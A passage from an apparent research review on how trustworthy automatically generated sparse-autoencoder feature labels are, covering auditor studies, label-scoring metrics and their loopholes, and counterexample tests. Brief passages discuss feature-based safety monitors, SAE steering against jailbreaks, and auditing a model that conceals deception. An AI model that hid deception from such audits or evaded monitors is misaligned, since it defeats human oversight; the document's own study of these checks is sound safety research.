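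They kept the SAE version because a reviewer can see which features contributed to a warning and in which layers. They accepted a loss of six to ten percentage points partly to get readable labels, so errors in those labels weaken the case for that choice.

For Gemma, the strongest features for predicting risk have sensible labels about passwords and logging in. But one of the top five for GPT-OSS is labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges". A reviewer who saw this label in an incident report couldn't tell whether the monitor had relied on an irrelevant feature or the label was wrong. Switching off the ten strongest features for predicting tool use in GPT-OSS changed four of ten test decisions. This shows that the monitor uses those features, but it doesn't test their labels or show that the agent relies on them.

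### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues studied how researchers judge labels when they look at the evidence. Three people with one to three years of experience in interpretability used DECODE to diagnose features from Gemma 2 9B. The tool shows a feature's excerpts, labels from three models and scores for each label. The participants put each feature into one of five categories: its label explains it well, it and another feature split one concept arbitrarily, its label misses a word pattern the excerpts share, its label misses a topic or tone they share, or its excerpts have no clear pattern.

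Each expert worked for about two hours and gave a final diagnosis to between 85 and 106 features. A classifier trained on those judgements then diagnosed the rest of the 16,384 features.

Kim and colleagues scored the results against reference diagnoses for 233 features using macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five categories. A rare category therefore counts as much as a common one. Only 27 features belonged to the two categories for missed patterns. Someone who never used those two categories but diagnosed every other feature correctly would be right 88% of the time and still score below 0.6.

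| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features diagnosed by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Macro-F1 of the expert's own diagnoses | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1 of diagnoses spread by the classifier | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Macro-F1 of both together | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The experts may have been better than these scores suggest. One of the paper's authors decided the reference diagnoses after reading Claude Opus 4.8's reasons for its own answers, so some of the experts' "errors" could be reasonable disagreements. The experts also disagreed with one another, mainly about how clear a pattern had to be before they called a feature well explained.

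The classifier's scores probably understate its performance on ordinary features, because DECODE deliberately directs experts to ambiguous cases and the reference set contains only features that at least one expert had inspected. The results for the whole SAE still need caution. Between 45% and 51% of the features were diagnosed as well explained, but the classifier made nearly all of those diagnoses. The first expert judged 41 features well explained by hand, and the final count, including the classifier's diagnoses, was 8,403.

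An auditor who relied only on a simple rule based on the labels' scores, without human judgement, would treat many meaningless features as understood. The rule accepted 58% of the features with no clear pattern as well explained, and recognised only 10% as having no clear pattern. The experts' diagnoses, including those the classifier extended to other features, recognised 67–87%.

The order in which people read the evidence may matter too. The second expert read a summary of what the models' labels had in common before looking at the excerpts. For one feature, the summary was the word "missing", so the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels. On a later look, the expert noticed phrases like "citation omitted" and accepted the labels. The same expert reversed two other judgements in this way, while the two experts who read the excerpts first reversed none for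 this reason. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the excerpts first. With only three experts, the difference could come from the individuals rather than the reading order, but the advice fits Avidan and Feitelson's finding that programmers who read code before seeing its names were less easily misled.

In this example, reading the labels first led an expert to reject good ones. The first expert used a label more successfully. This expert couldn't find a pattern in one feature's excerpts, so they took "careful examination of records" from the models' labels as a hypothesis, checked it against the excerpts and found several that didn't fit.

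### Noticing an error and leaving it there

The experts in DECODE were asked to find bad labels, but people busy with another task may notice a bad label and still use it. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people with some auditing experience to look for problems in AI image generators, such as racial bias or distorted faces. The labels in this study described images, not features. A model sorted the generated images by various criteria, and charts showed how many fell into each group.

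Many participants noticed mistakes in the sorting, but only about half tried to correct them or asked the model to label the images again. Many ended up trusting the wrong results. The paper gives no exact counts, and the study wasn't designed to measure this. Most participants were students in a short session with little at stake, so professional auditors might be more careful. But people can often see at a glance that an image's label is wrong, whereas they have to read many excerpts to check a feature's label.

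When the model suggested what to check, participants also took 78–87% of their criteria from its suggestions. One expert auditor preferred to examine the images directly, and said that if they had started with the AI suggestions, they would have relied on them and missed things, "since I am a lazy person".

People bookmarked fewer charts or images as evidence when they had these suggestions (0.8 or 0.9 per prompt, compared with 1.2 without them). But they always used the plainest version of the tool first, so they may have been tired or running out of new findings by the time the suggestions appeared.

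### Choosing features without reading labels

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by choosing features based on their activations. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers, mostly at Apple, used 2,020 pairs of prompts, each containing a harmful request on its own and the same request inside a jailbreak.

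The researchers compared each feature's average activation on the words of the request in the two versions. They used a statistical test, corrected for testing tens of thousands of features at once, to find features that shifted consistently across the pairs. They then steered the features with the largest consistent shifts back towards their normal values. This made four models safer, including against kinds of jailbreak that the researchers hadn't used to choose the features.

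A good defence often needed tens or hundreds of features. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because they steered only a handful of features, and that they may have trusted automatic descriptions too much when choosing them. This is plausible, but the main experiments by Assogba and colleagues compare statistical ways of choosing features and don't include features chosen by label.

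An auditor could compare a model's honest and deceptive answers to the same question, then examine the features whose activations differ most. A bad label wouldn't affect which features are selected, because the comparison doesn't use labels. But the auditor would need examples of deception, which are hard to get if the model conceals it, and would still have to work out what each selected feature means.

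### Checking the labels that people will read

People who rely on labels can check them first. The Barclays researchers check each label against the excerpts it was written from and, where possible, against Neuronpedia's description, which they treat as a cross-check and not as ground truth. This is sensible, but agreement between two labels proves little if both came from similar excerpts. Two labelling models could easily be given the same sentences about hazards and both produce labels that omit photography.

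*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the labels in its own figures. The features come from the matrix a model uses to score possible next tokens, so each feature corresponds to a list of tokens and there are no excerpts to sample. One author checked 99 model-written labels and rated 85 as readable, including some ambiguous ones. The other 14 described only things like capital letters and spacing. Only 66 of the 99 labels also supported the point the figure was making.

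One feature for "happy" and "happily" slightly raised the score of "guilty" in a sentence about a jury. The label was accurate but didn't help explain the legal meaning of "guilty". The main text draws conclusions only from features that passed both checks. GPT-5.6 Sol also classified the features from their tokens, without seeing the author's ratings. It agreed with the author in 81.8% of cases and usually rated features more favorably when they differed.

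*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, a project by the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind, presents a detector that can list the features that contributed most to classifying a text as AI-written, along with their descriptions. A teacher might use this explanation to decide whether to accuse a student. The stricter version of the detector uses only features whose descriptions score above 0.7. A score of 1 would mean that a model using the description ranked texts by activation perfectly. The paper's tables show this score beside each description. For instance, one of the strongest signs that Llama wrote a peer review is a feature described as "the word 'thorough'", with a score of 0.892.

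The researchers also had a model rewrite documents to remove only what a feature's description mentioned, then checked whether the detector's output moved in the direction that the feature's contribution implied. It did for 89–99% of features in peer reviews, but for only 60–81% in more varied text.

A description can be too broad and still get a high score. If a feature fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the corpus contains "Tom" only there, the description "Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check of a sample of features, about half the descriptions were almost exactly right and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A student could therefore receive an explanation that only partly matches what the feature responded to.

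Showing people a score may not change how they use a label. Two of the three experts who used DECODE gave the scores little or no weight, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them. The text detector avoids this problem by removing features that score below a threshold before anyone reads them.

### How far the experiments on code apply

None of these studies gave some auditors correct labels and others incorrect labels for the same features, so they can't show how often a wrong label leads an auditor to a wrong conclusion. Kim and colleagues chose case studies over a controlled experiment because the task needs so much expertise. The *Vipera* experiment compared versions of an interface.

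In studies of decompiled code, skilled people sometimes accepted a plausible name even when the code on their screen contradicted it. Auditors probably make the same kind of mistake with feature labels. Overtrust could be stronger with features, because their pages often show only excerpts that fit the label. It could also be weaker, because interpretability researchers have more reason to expect bad labels than the study participants had to expect bad names.

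Researchers could measure how labels affect an audit by training a model to have a known hidden behaviour and asking auditors to find it. All the auditors would get the same features and excerpts, but some would see correct labels, some would see plausible but wrong labels on the features involved in that behaviour, and some would see no labels. Recording which feature pages the auditors opened would show whether wrong labels kept them from finding the right features or misled them after they had found them.

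## Scores that test whether a description predicts activations

Most scores for feature labels measure how well a second model, given only the label, can predict where the feature fires. A faithful description of a feature's inputs should make this prediction possible, but a label that is much too broad can also pass. On one widely used set of test items, a program that counts marked words scores higher than the models that read the labels.

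### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the method OpenAI used for its GPT-2 neurons, the scoring model predicts the activation on every token, from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, calculated over all the tokens together. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $\hat{a}_i$ is the prediction, and a bar means an average, then

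$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

A score of 1 means the predictions follow the activations perfectly, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves the score unchanged, so the scoring model has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

Paulo and colleagues introduced detection and fuzzing, two tests that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers from the scoring model. The model judges whole passages in detection and marked tokens in fuzzing.

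The paper's example is a label about positions in American football, especially the tight end. In detection, the scoring model should accept a sentence about "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, it should accept the first sentence if "tight end" is marked, but reject a sentence about football coaches if only the word "about" is marked. A label that gives the right word but not the context can do well in fuzzing and worse in detection.

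A common score for both tests is balanced accuracy, the average of two success rates:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating items accepted} + \text{share of non-activating items rejected}\right).$$

The averaging matters because the two groups often differ in size. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for one GPT-2 SAE each contain 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. A scoring model that always answered "yes" would be right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

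### A neuron that fires on pets

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a small example to show how the choice of measure can favour the wrong label. They imagine a neuron in an image model that fires on pets, and test it on six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the first three. They compare four possible labels using three measures:

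- Recall is the share of the pictures that activate the neuron that also fit the label.
- Precision is the share of the pictures that fit the label that also activate the neuron.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
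| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" has perfect precision because the neuron fires on every dog. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for any other description.

Researchers often show people a neuron's top-activating examples and ask whether the label fits them. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, this measures only recall, so it favours labels that are too broad. Checking a label against a feature's page of excerpts has the same problem.

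### Adding and removing labels at random

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for measures. Both start with a neuron's correct concept and a list of the inputs that contain it. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs from the list, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random other inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates a description that is too broad. A good measure should give the altered list a lower score than the original, because it describes the neuron less well.

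They applied 18 measures to neurons from vision and language models, and to simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in every test. The five that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and IoU. The table shows how often the scores of some of these measures fell for the real neurons.

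| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation, half of the sample from the strongest activations | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% |

The usual versions of all three label scores fail the extra-labels test. Detection and fuzzing often use balanced accuracy or a related measure, AUC, both of which fail. Simulation uses correlation, but usually on "top-and-random" samples, which mix a feature's strongest excerpts with random ones.

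Features fire so rarely that some scores can miss a label that is far too broad. Suppose a feature fires on 100 passages in a million, and its label fits those 100 and another 100 besides. The label is twice as broad as it should be, and its F1 is 0.67. But its balanced accuracy is 0.99995, because it excludes nearly all of the 999,900 passages on which the feature doesn't fire. A detection test that uses ten random non-activating passages has only about a 0.1% chance of including any of the extra 100. Computing F1 on the same small test wouldn't help, because the sample would still almost never include the passages that expose the error.

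Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using neurons whose meaning they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, but its score dropped to 0.66 with top-and-random samples, slightly below plain recall (0.67). They present their two tests as a minimum requirement, so a measure that passes can still have other weaknesses.

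### A high score without reading the label

Even a score that uses a good measure can mislead if the test items contain clues to the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. The models that had scored the labels, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that counted the marked tokens in each passage, without using the label or the text, reached 0.969.

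The number of marks can reveal whether a passage activates the feature, because of how the software places them. In an activating passage, it marks the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. A non-activating passage has no such tokens, so the software marks some at random. It decides how many by averaging the number of active tokens in the activating passages and rounding up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which don't get marks in the activating passages, so it tends to be too high. Non-activating passages end up with 3.6 marks on average and activating ones with 1.9. For one feature, every non-activating passage had two marks and every activating passage had one, so counting the marks gave 25 correct answers out of 25.

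Chen's rule uses the number of marks that the non-activating passages get in each test, and answers "yes" to any passage with a different number. A scoring model isn't given this number, so the comparison is a little unfair. Chen therefore tried a rule that doesn't use it, which answers "yes" if a passage has fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the test. This scored 0.905. Chen chose that rule after seeing the data, but then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the models. On 27 tests of features from a Gemma model, its lead over the scoring models could have been due to chance.

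Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen regenerated them with a version of Neuronpedia's scoring code. That version reproduced the order of the passages in every stored test, which is good evidence that the marks are right.

Simulation has similar weaknesses. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 excerpts are usually 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token 91% of the time. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all the others, without using a label, gives an average correlation of 0.732. Chen also trained a small model to predict which tokens in these excerpts activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features when it had their labels, and 0.438 when it was trained and tested without labels.

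Half of the excerpts in OpenAI's simulation data activate the neuron strongly, and the rest are random. On 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A rule that used each excerpt's average activation, but no information about individual tokens, would have scored 0.288. A label can therefore earn a fair score by helping the scoring model recognise the strongly activating excerpts, even if it doesn't help it predict which words in them matter.

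### Whether the clues changed any conclusions

Chen tested whether the scoring models also relied on the number of marks by giving the non-activating passages the same patterns of marks as the activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, but Llama 3.1 70B's score of 0.861 changed by only 0.001. Llama's score apparently depended on the text, not the number of marks.

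Gemini 2.0 Flash may also have used whether the middle token was marked, since it nearly always is in activating passages and almost never is in the others. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if the middle token was unmarked. Llama was only about four points less likely to accept the same passages, which suggests that Gemini's drop wasn't just because they were harder to judge.

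Chen doesn't show that any published ranking of features or SAEs is wrong. One test compared a single scoring model's rankings of 49 features on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on ordinary text without the position clue. The rankings were fairly similar (a rank correlation of 0.73), and the test didn't show that the clue had changed the order. But this is weak evidence that the clue leaves rankings unchanged. When Chen planted a position clue, it raised the scores but hardly changed the ranking, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a real reordering.

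Chen also checked a published comparison in which an SAE with 131,000 features per layer scored slightly higher than one with 16,000 (0.76 against 0.73). Removing the clues changed the gap by only 0.004. However, the smaller SAE was slightly ahead in Chen's own run even before the clues were removed, possibly by chance, so the run neither confirms nor refutes the published result.

Chen proposes a rule for deciding when a score is evidence about a label. Let $f$ be the scoring model, $e$ the label, $\tilde{e}$ a label taken from a different feature, and $S_G$ the best score that any rule in a chosen set achieves without reading a label. The score counts as evidence only if

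$$\mathrm{score}(f; e) > S_G \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{score}(f; \tilde{e}) \le S_G.$$

The scoring model has to beat every label-free rule on the same items, and lose that advantage when the labels are shuffled. The 0.838 from Neuronpedia's tests does not beat every such rule, although Llama was probably reading the text. The requirement also depends on someone thinking of the right rules. Chen found one of the strongest rules for the current version of EleutherAI's software only after looking at the data.

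### Features from networks with random weights

People also use average scores to judge whether an SAE has found anything meaningful in a model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on Pythia, open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size. One version randomised all the weights, and another kept the trained vectors that represent tokens at the network's input and output. They then trained SAEs on the original and randomised networks, and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 features from each SAE.

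Trained and randomised networks got similar scores in many settings. Their fuzzing scores overlapped for the largest model and differed more clearly for the smallest. The scores still carried some information. They fell to about the level of guessing when, as a control, Heap and colleagues gave the network a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that it couldn't tell that two occurrences were the same word.

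A random network can score well because it still receives a consistent signal for each word. An SAE can pick out that signal, and a model can easily label it. In one randomised network, a feature's three strongest excerpts all activate it on the word "tasks", and another feature's all activate it on "small". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread across different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$ in its top-activating examples, the spread is

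$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t,$$

which is zero for a feature that fires on a single token. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers. In the randomised ones it stayed low. The trained networks also had some features that fired on many different tokens and still scored well, as one would expect if they responded to an idea and not a word.

This doesn't show that labels for trained models are wrong, since a label like "the word 'tasks'" can accurately describe what a feature fires on, even in a random network. But its score isn't evidence that the network understands anything about tasks. Likewise, an auditor who finds a high-scoring feature for the word "lie" can't conclude from the score that the network has learned anything about lying, because a network that hadn't could also have such a feature.

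### Changing the test and keeping the feature

A score can also change a lot when the feature stays the same. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while varying one part of the process at a time. They used four text collections, five random draws of excerpts, two labelling models and three rewordings of each label, and also compared three SAE designs.

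They measured how consistently features kept their scores with the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in one feature's score when the test changes. An ICC of 1 means that each feature always gets the same score. Values below 0.5 are usually considered poor, and estimates can fall slightly below zero. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

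| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of excerpts | -0.02, -0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Labelling model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on a label's wording but varied heavily with which excerpts the software happened to draw. For one Pythia feature, five draws led to almost identical labels, yet the simulation score ranged from -0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. For most scores, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another little more than they would by chance. Anyone who uses these scores to choose which features to study could get a different list by rerunning the test.

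The choice of SAE design mattered much less, accounting for at most 3% of the variation in seven of eight combinations of model and score, and 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus. (These figures come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives slightly different ones.) The text and the draw of excerpts together accounted for more than half in seven of the eight. A small difference in score between two SAEs in different papers could therefore easily come from differences in the text and excerpts used to test them.

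Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that some of this variation is legitimate, because a feature may behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles. But scores also differed between two similar collections of general web text. The small effect of SAE design is harder to interpret, because the three designs may have produced equally understandable features.

The usual tests may be more stable than this, for two reasons. The simulation prompt printed in the paper calls for one number per text, not one per token, so each correlation may be based on very few numbers. And the fuzzing scores for Pythia averaged only about 0.55, which is too close to the 0.5 expected from guessing to rank features reliably. The scoring models in Chen's data did much better at fuzzing, so van der Ben and colleagues' warning against relying on fuzzing alone may not apply as strongly there.

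A score reported on its own is hard to interpret. Chen found that lengthening excerpts from 17 to 64 tokens lowered one scoring model's average simulation score by 0.08, even though the features and labels stayed the same. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating a test with several random draws and reporting how well the results agree, as well as the text used, the number of excerpts and the labelling model.

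### Why researchers still use these scores

An SAE can have millions of features, and no one has another way to check that many labels at a reasonable price. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 labels on 100 passages each, using Llama 3.1 70B:

| Method | Cost per 100,000 labels |
|---|---|
| Detection | $588 |
| Fuzzing | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 |

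At these prices, running detection on all roughly five million features in Qwen-Scope would cost about $30,000. Van der Ben and colleagues write that tests that intervene on a model to check a feature's effects don't yet scale this far, and they want researchers to use label scores more carefully rather than abandon them.

The scores also partly agree with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels matched particular passages, on a scale from "not related" to "describes the activation". Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. But people who judge a label one passage at a time may also miss that it is too broad.

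Chen's test on ordinary text is the best evidence that a score can reflect the label. For 49 GPT-2 features, Chen cut 64-token excerpts from web pages so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the excerpt. Half of the excerpts activated the feature and half were random. Always predicting the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between listed answers instead of writing text, reached 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when given labels from other features. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached 0.194 and 0.019, respectively.

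Jev's result meets both of Chen's conditions, and most of its score came from picking out the right tokens within an excerpt, so the labels contained real information about where the features fire. But a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activation, so either the labels were far from complete or Jev applied them imperfectly.

### Scoring a feature without a description

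A label can score poorly because of the feature it describes, so Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, propose testing the feature without a label. In their main method, intruder detection, a person or model sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature to a similar degree, and must pick out the one that doesn't activate it at all. Someone who can do this reliably has understood the pattern, even if they couldn't put it into words.

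The two researchers tried this themselves on 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They were right 78% of the time when the passages came from the top tenth of a feature's activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, so a model can probably do most of this work.

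Intruder detection could help explain a low label score. If people can easily spot the intruder, the feature has a clear pattern that the label or the scoring model has missed. If they can't, rewriting the label probably won't help. The passages in this test also have marked tokens, which are random in the intruder. Paulo and Belrose give the intruder the average number of marks in the other passages, which should mostly prevent it from being identified by counting marks, but the positions of the marks could still be a clue.

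They also tried a method that needs much less compute, which checks whether a feature's activating passages have similar embeddings. Its scores correlated less well with the human results (0.48), probably because the small embedding model wasn't sensitive enough to which tokens were marked.

### Which errors a score can reveal

Prediction scores are best at finding labels that have little to do with the text on which a feature fires. They are much less useful for finding errors that only show up in unusual text, and they can't detect errors in a label's claims about anything other than when the feature fires.

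| Error in the label | Would a typical score reveal it? |
|---|---|
| It has nothing to do with the feature | Yes. The scoring model should do no better than with a label from another feature |
| It fits the passage but names the wrong word | Usually in fuzzing and simulation, but often not in detection |
| It leaves out weaker or rarer activations | Only if the test includes them, which tests based on the strongest examples don't |
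| It is too broad | Rarely, if the non-activating passages are random |
| It fits several similar features equally well | No, because each feature has its own separate test |
| It is wrong about the feature's effect on the output | No, because the test never looks at the output |

Using more than one score helps catch errors like Claude Haiku 4.5's labelling of the feature for television as the preposition "on". If the feature's excerpts mostly contain phrases like "on television", a scoring model could pick the right passages in detection because they contain "on". In fuzzing, "television" would be marked, and the scoring model should judge that the label doesn't fit.

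A low score is a reason to look at a feature more closely, but it doesn't prove that the label is wrong, since careful descriptions by experts can also score badly. If the test has no obvious clues, a high score is decent evidence that the label fits the feature's typical excerpts. How much more it shows depends on the non-activating passages, and Paulo and colleagues say that researchers need a better way to choose these. For a text feature that fires on pets, ten passages about bears and monkeys would be a much harder test of the label "animals" than ten random passages.

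## Tests that try to prove a label wrong

A label can score well just by fitting a feature's typical excerpts, so researchers have looked for harder tests. One option is to replace the random non-activating passages in a detection test with passages that closely resemble the activating ones. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) did this in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* to catch labels that are too broad, and exposed biases in existing labelling methods. Existing text may not contain the passage that would expose a mistake, so other tests use newly written text.

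### Writing new text from the label

If a label is right, text written to fit it should activate the feature. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, gave a model only a feature's label and asked it to write sentences that would activate the feature. A sentence counted as a success if it raised the activation above half the highest value in the feature's ten top-activating examples. They tested ten features in each of four layers of three models, using labels that GPT-5 wrote with Neuronpedia's method.

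The success rate averaged 30%, ranging from 9% to 75% depending on the model and layer. The same labels did much better at predicting activations on existing text, with average correlations of 0.52 to 0.70. In layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.65, but only 9% of the new sentences worked.

One label in that layer described negative contractions that use "n't". The feature fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". A label for a Gemma feature mentioned locks in multithreaded code, where a lock stops two parts of a program from using the same data at once. The label didn't specify whether other locks counted, and the sentence "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate the feature.

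Han and colleagues propose SAGE, an AI agent that writes several possible labels, tests each on new sentences and revises them. Its labels raised the average success rate to 59%. This is a real improvement, but SAGE had an advantage because it develops its labels using much the same kind of test.

With ten features per layer, each percentage is rough. The threshold also counts a weak activation as a failure. And the test can't detect a label that is too narrow, such as "dogs" for a neuron that fires on all pets.

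### Writing new text from the excerpts

When new text that matches a feature's label fails to activate the feature, the label may be wrong, or the feature may respond to its concept only some of the time. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these two explanations by generating text without using the label. They show GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate the feature and ask it to write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those ten that activate it.

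They also gave GPT-4.1-mini a model-written label along with the excerpts. The new texts then activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general or imprecise.

In an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features tested had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts written by GPT-4.1-mini, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Raters who didn't know where each text came from then assessed 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real excerpts, compared with 83% for excerpts that did activate it. The failures therefore don't seem to come from bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini, although one of the three researchers helped with the rating.

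The 82 features are only 6% of the high-scoring ones, but the test left out the features most likely to do badly. Tian and colleagues dropped any feature that fired too rarely or stopped firing when they shortened its excerpts, which removed 79% of the features they had sampled from this SAE.

Average sensitivity was lower for larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is "absorption", in which a general feature doesn't fire when a more specific one does. For example, a feature for mathematics might not fire on texts about algebra because the SAE has a separate feature for algebra.

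For a feature like that, almost any natural label is too broad, and a better labelling model won't help much. Running both tests can show whether the problem is the label or the feature. If the feature fires on texts written from its excerpts but not on texts written from its label, the problem is probably the label. If it fires on neither, the problem is probably the feature. Neither test detects unrelated text that also activates the feature.

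### Counterexamples to "reasoning" features

A search for counterexamples can look both for text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature and for text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on features that supposedly represent reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

Researchers usually find "reasoning" features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text and picking the features that differ most. The label comes from this selection method rather than from a labelling model, but it is the same sort of claim. Step-by-step solutions contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's", so the comparison will also pick up features that respond only to those phrases.

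Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the largest differences in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into ordinary web text, for example by putting three of them at the start. Depending on the combination, the insertion method that worked best raised the activation of 45–90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. In the 14 combinations in the main results, 23–66% of features showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

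For features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini saw the tokens and excerpts that activated a feature most strongly and proposed what the feature might detect. It then tried to activate the feature with text that contained no reasoning, and to keep it inactive by rewording the original reasoning. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning, and reworded reasoning counted if it produced less than 5% of that activation. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

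It examined 248 features and judged none of them to be genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings like "Let's break down" or to formal phrases like "We are given".

The researchers also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might prefer such phrases. Suppose the model's activation on a piece of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is a direction for a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, spread at random over $n$ other directions. The penalty that keeps an SAE's features sparse, with strength $\lambda$, shrinks every component by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue is one large component, so it mostly survives. The rest consists of many small components, and the expected squared size of what survives is at most

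$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and $n = 100$, the cue keeps 64% of its squared size and the rest keeps at most about 5%. With $n = 400$, the rest keeps less than 0.01%. This is a simplified model of how an SAE represents an activation, and it ignores how the SAE learns its directions, so it shows only that the bias is possible.

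None of the 248 features passed, but the test is very hard to pass. A feature has to activate on reasoning however it is worded and on nothing else, and a capable model both searches for exceptions and gives the verdict. Even a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge might fail such a thorough search. The main experiments didn't include any feature already known to be genuine, so they don't show how often a good one would pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that a model might spread its reasoning over many features. Still, the results are good evidence that activating much more on reasoning than on ordinary text isn't enough to make a feature a "reasoning feature".

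The search took about two hours on one GPU for up to 20 features, plus the cost of using Gemini. A label that survives has been tested only against the exceptions Gemini generated, and the search doesn't check how the feature affects the output.

### Comparing a feature with its neighbours

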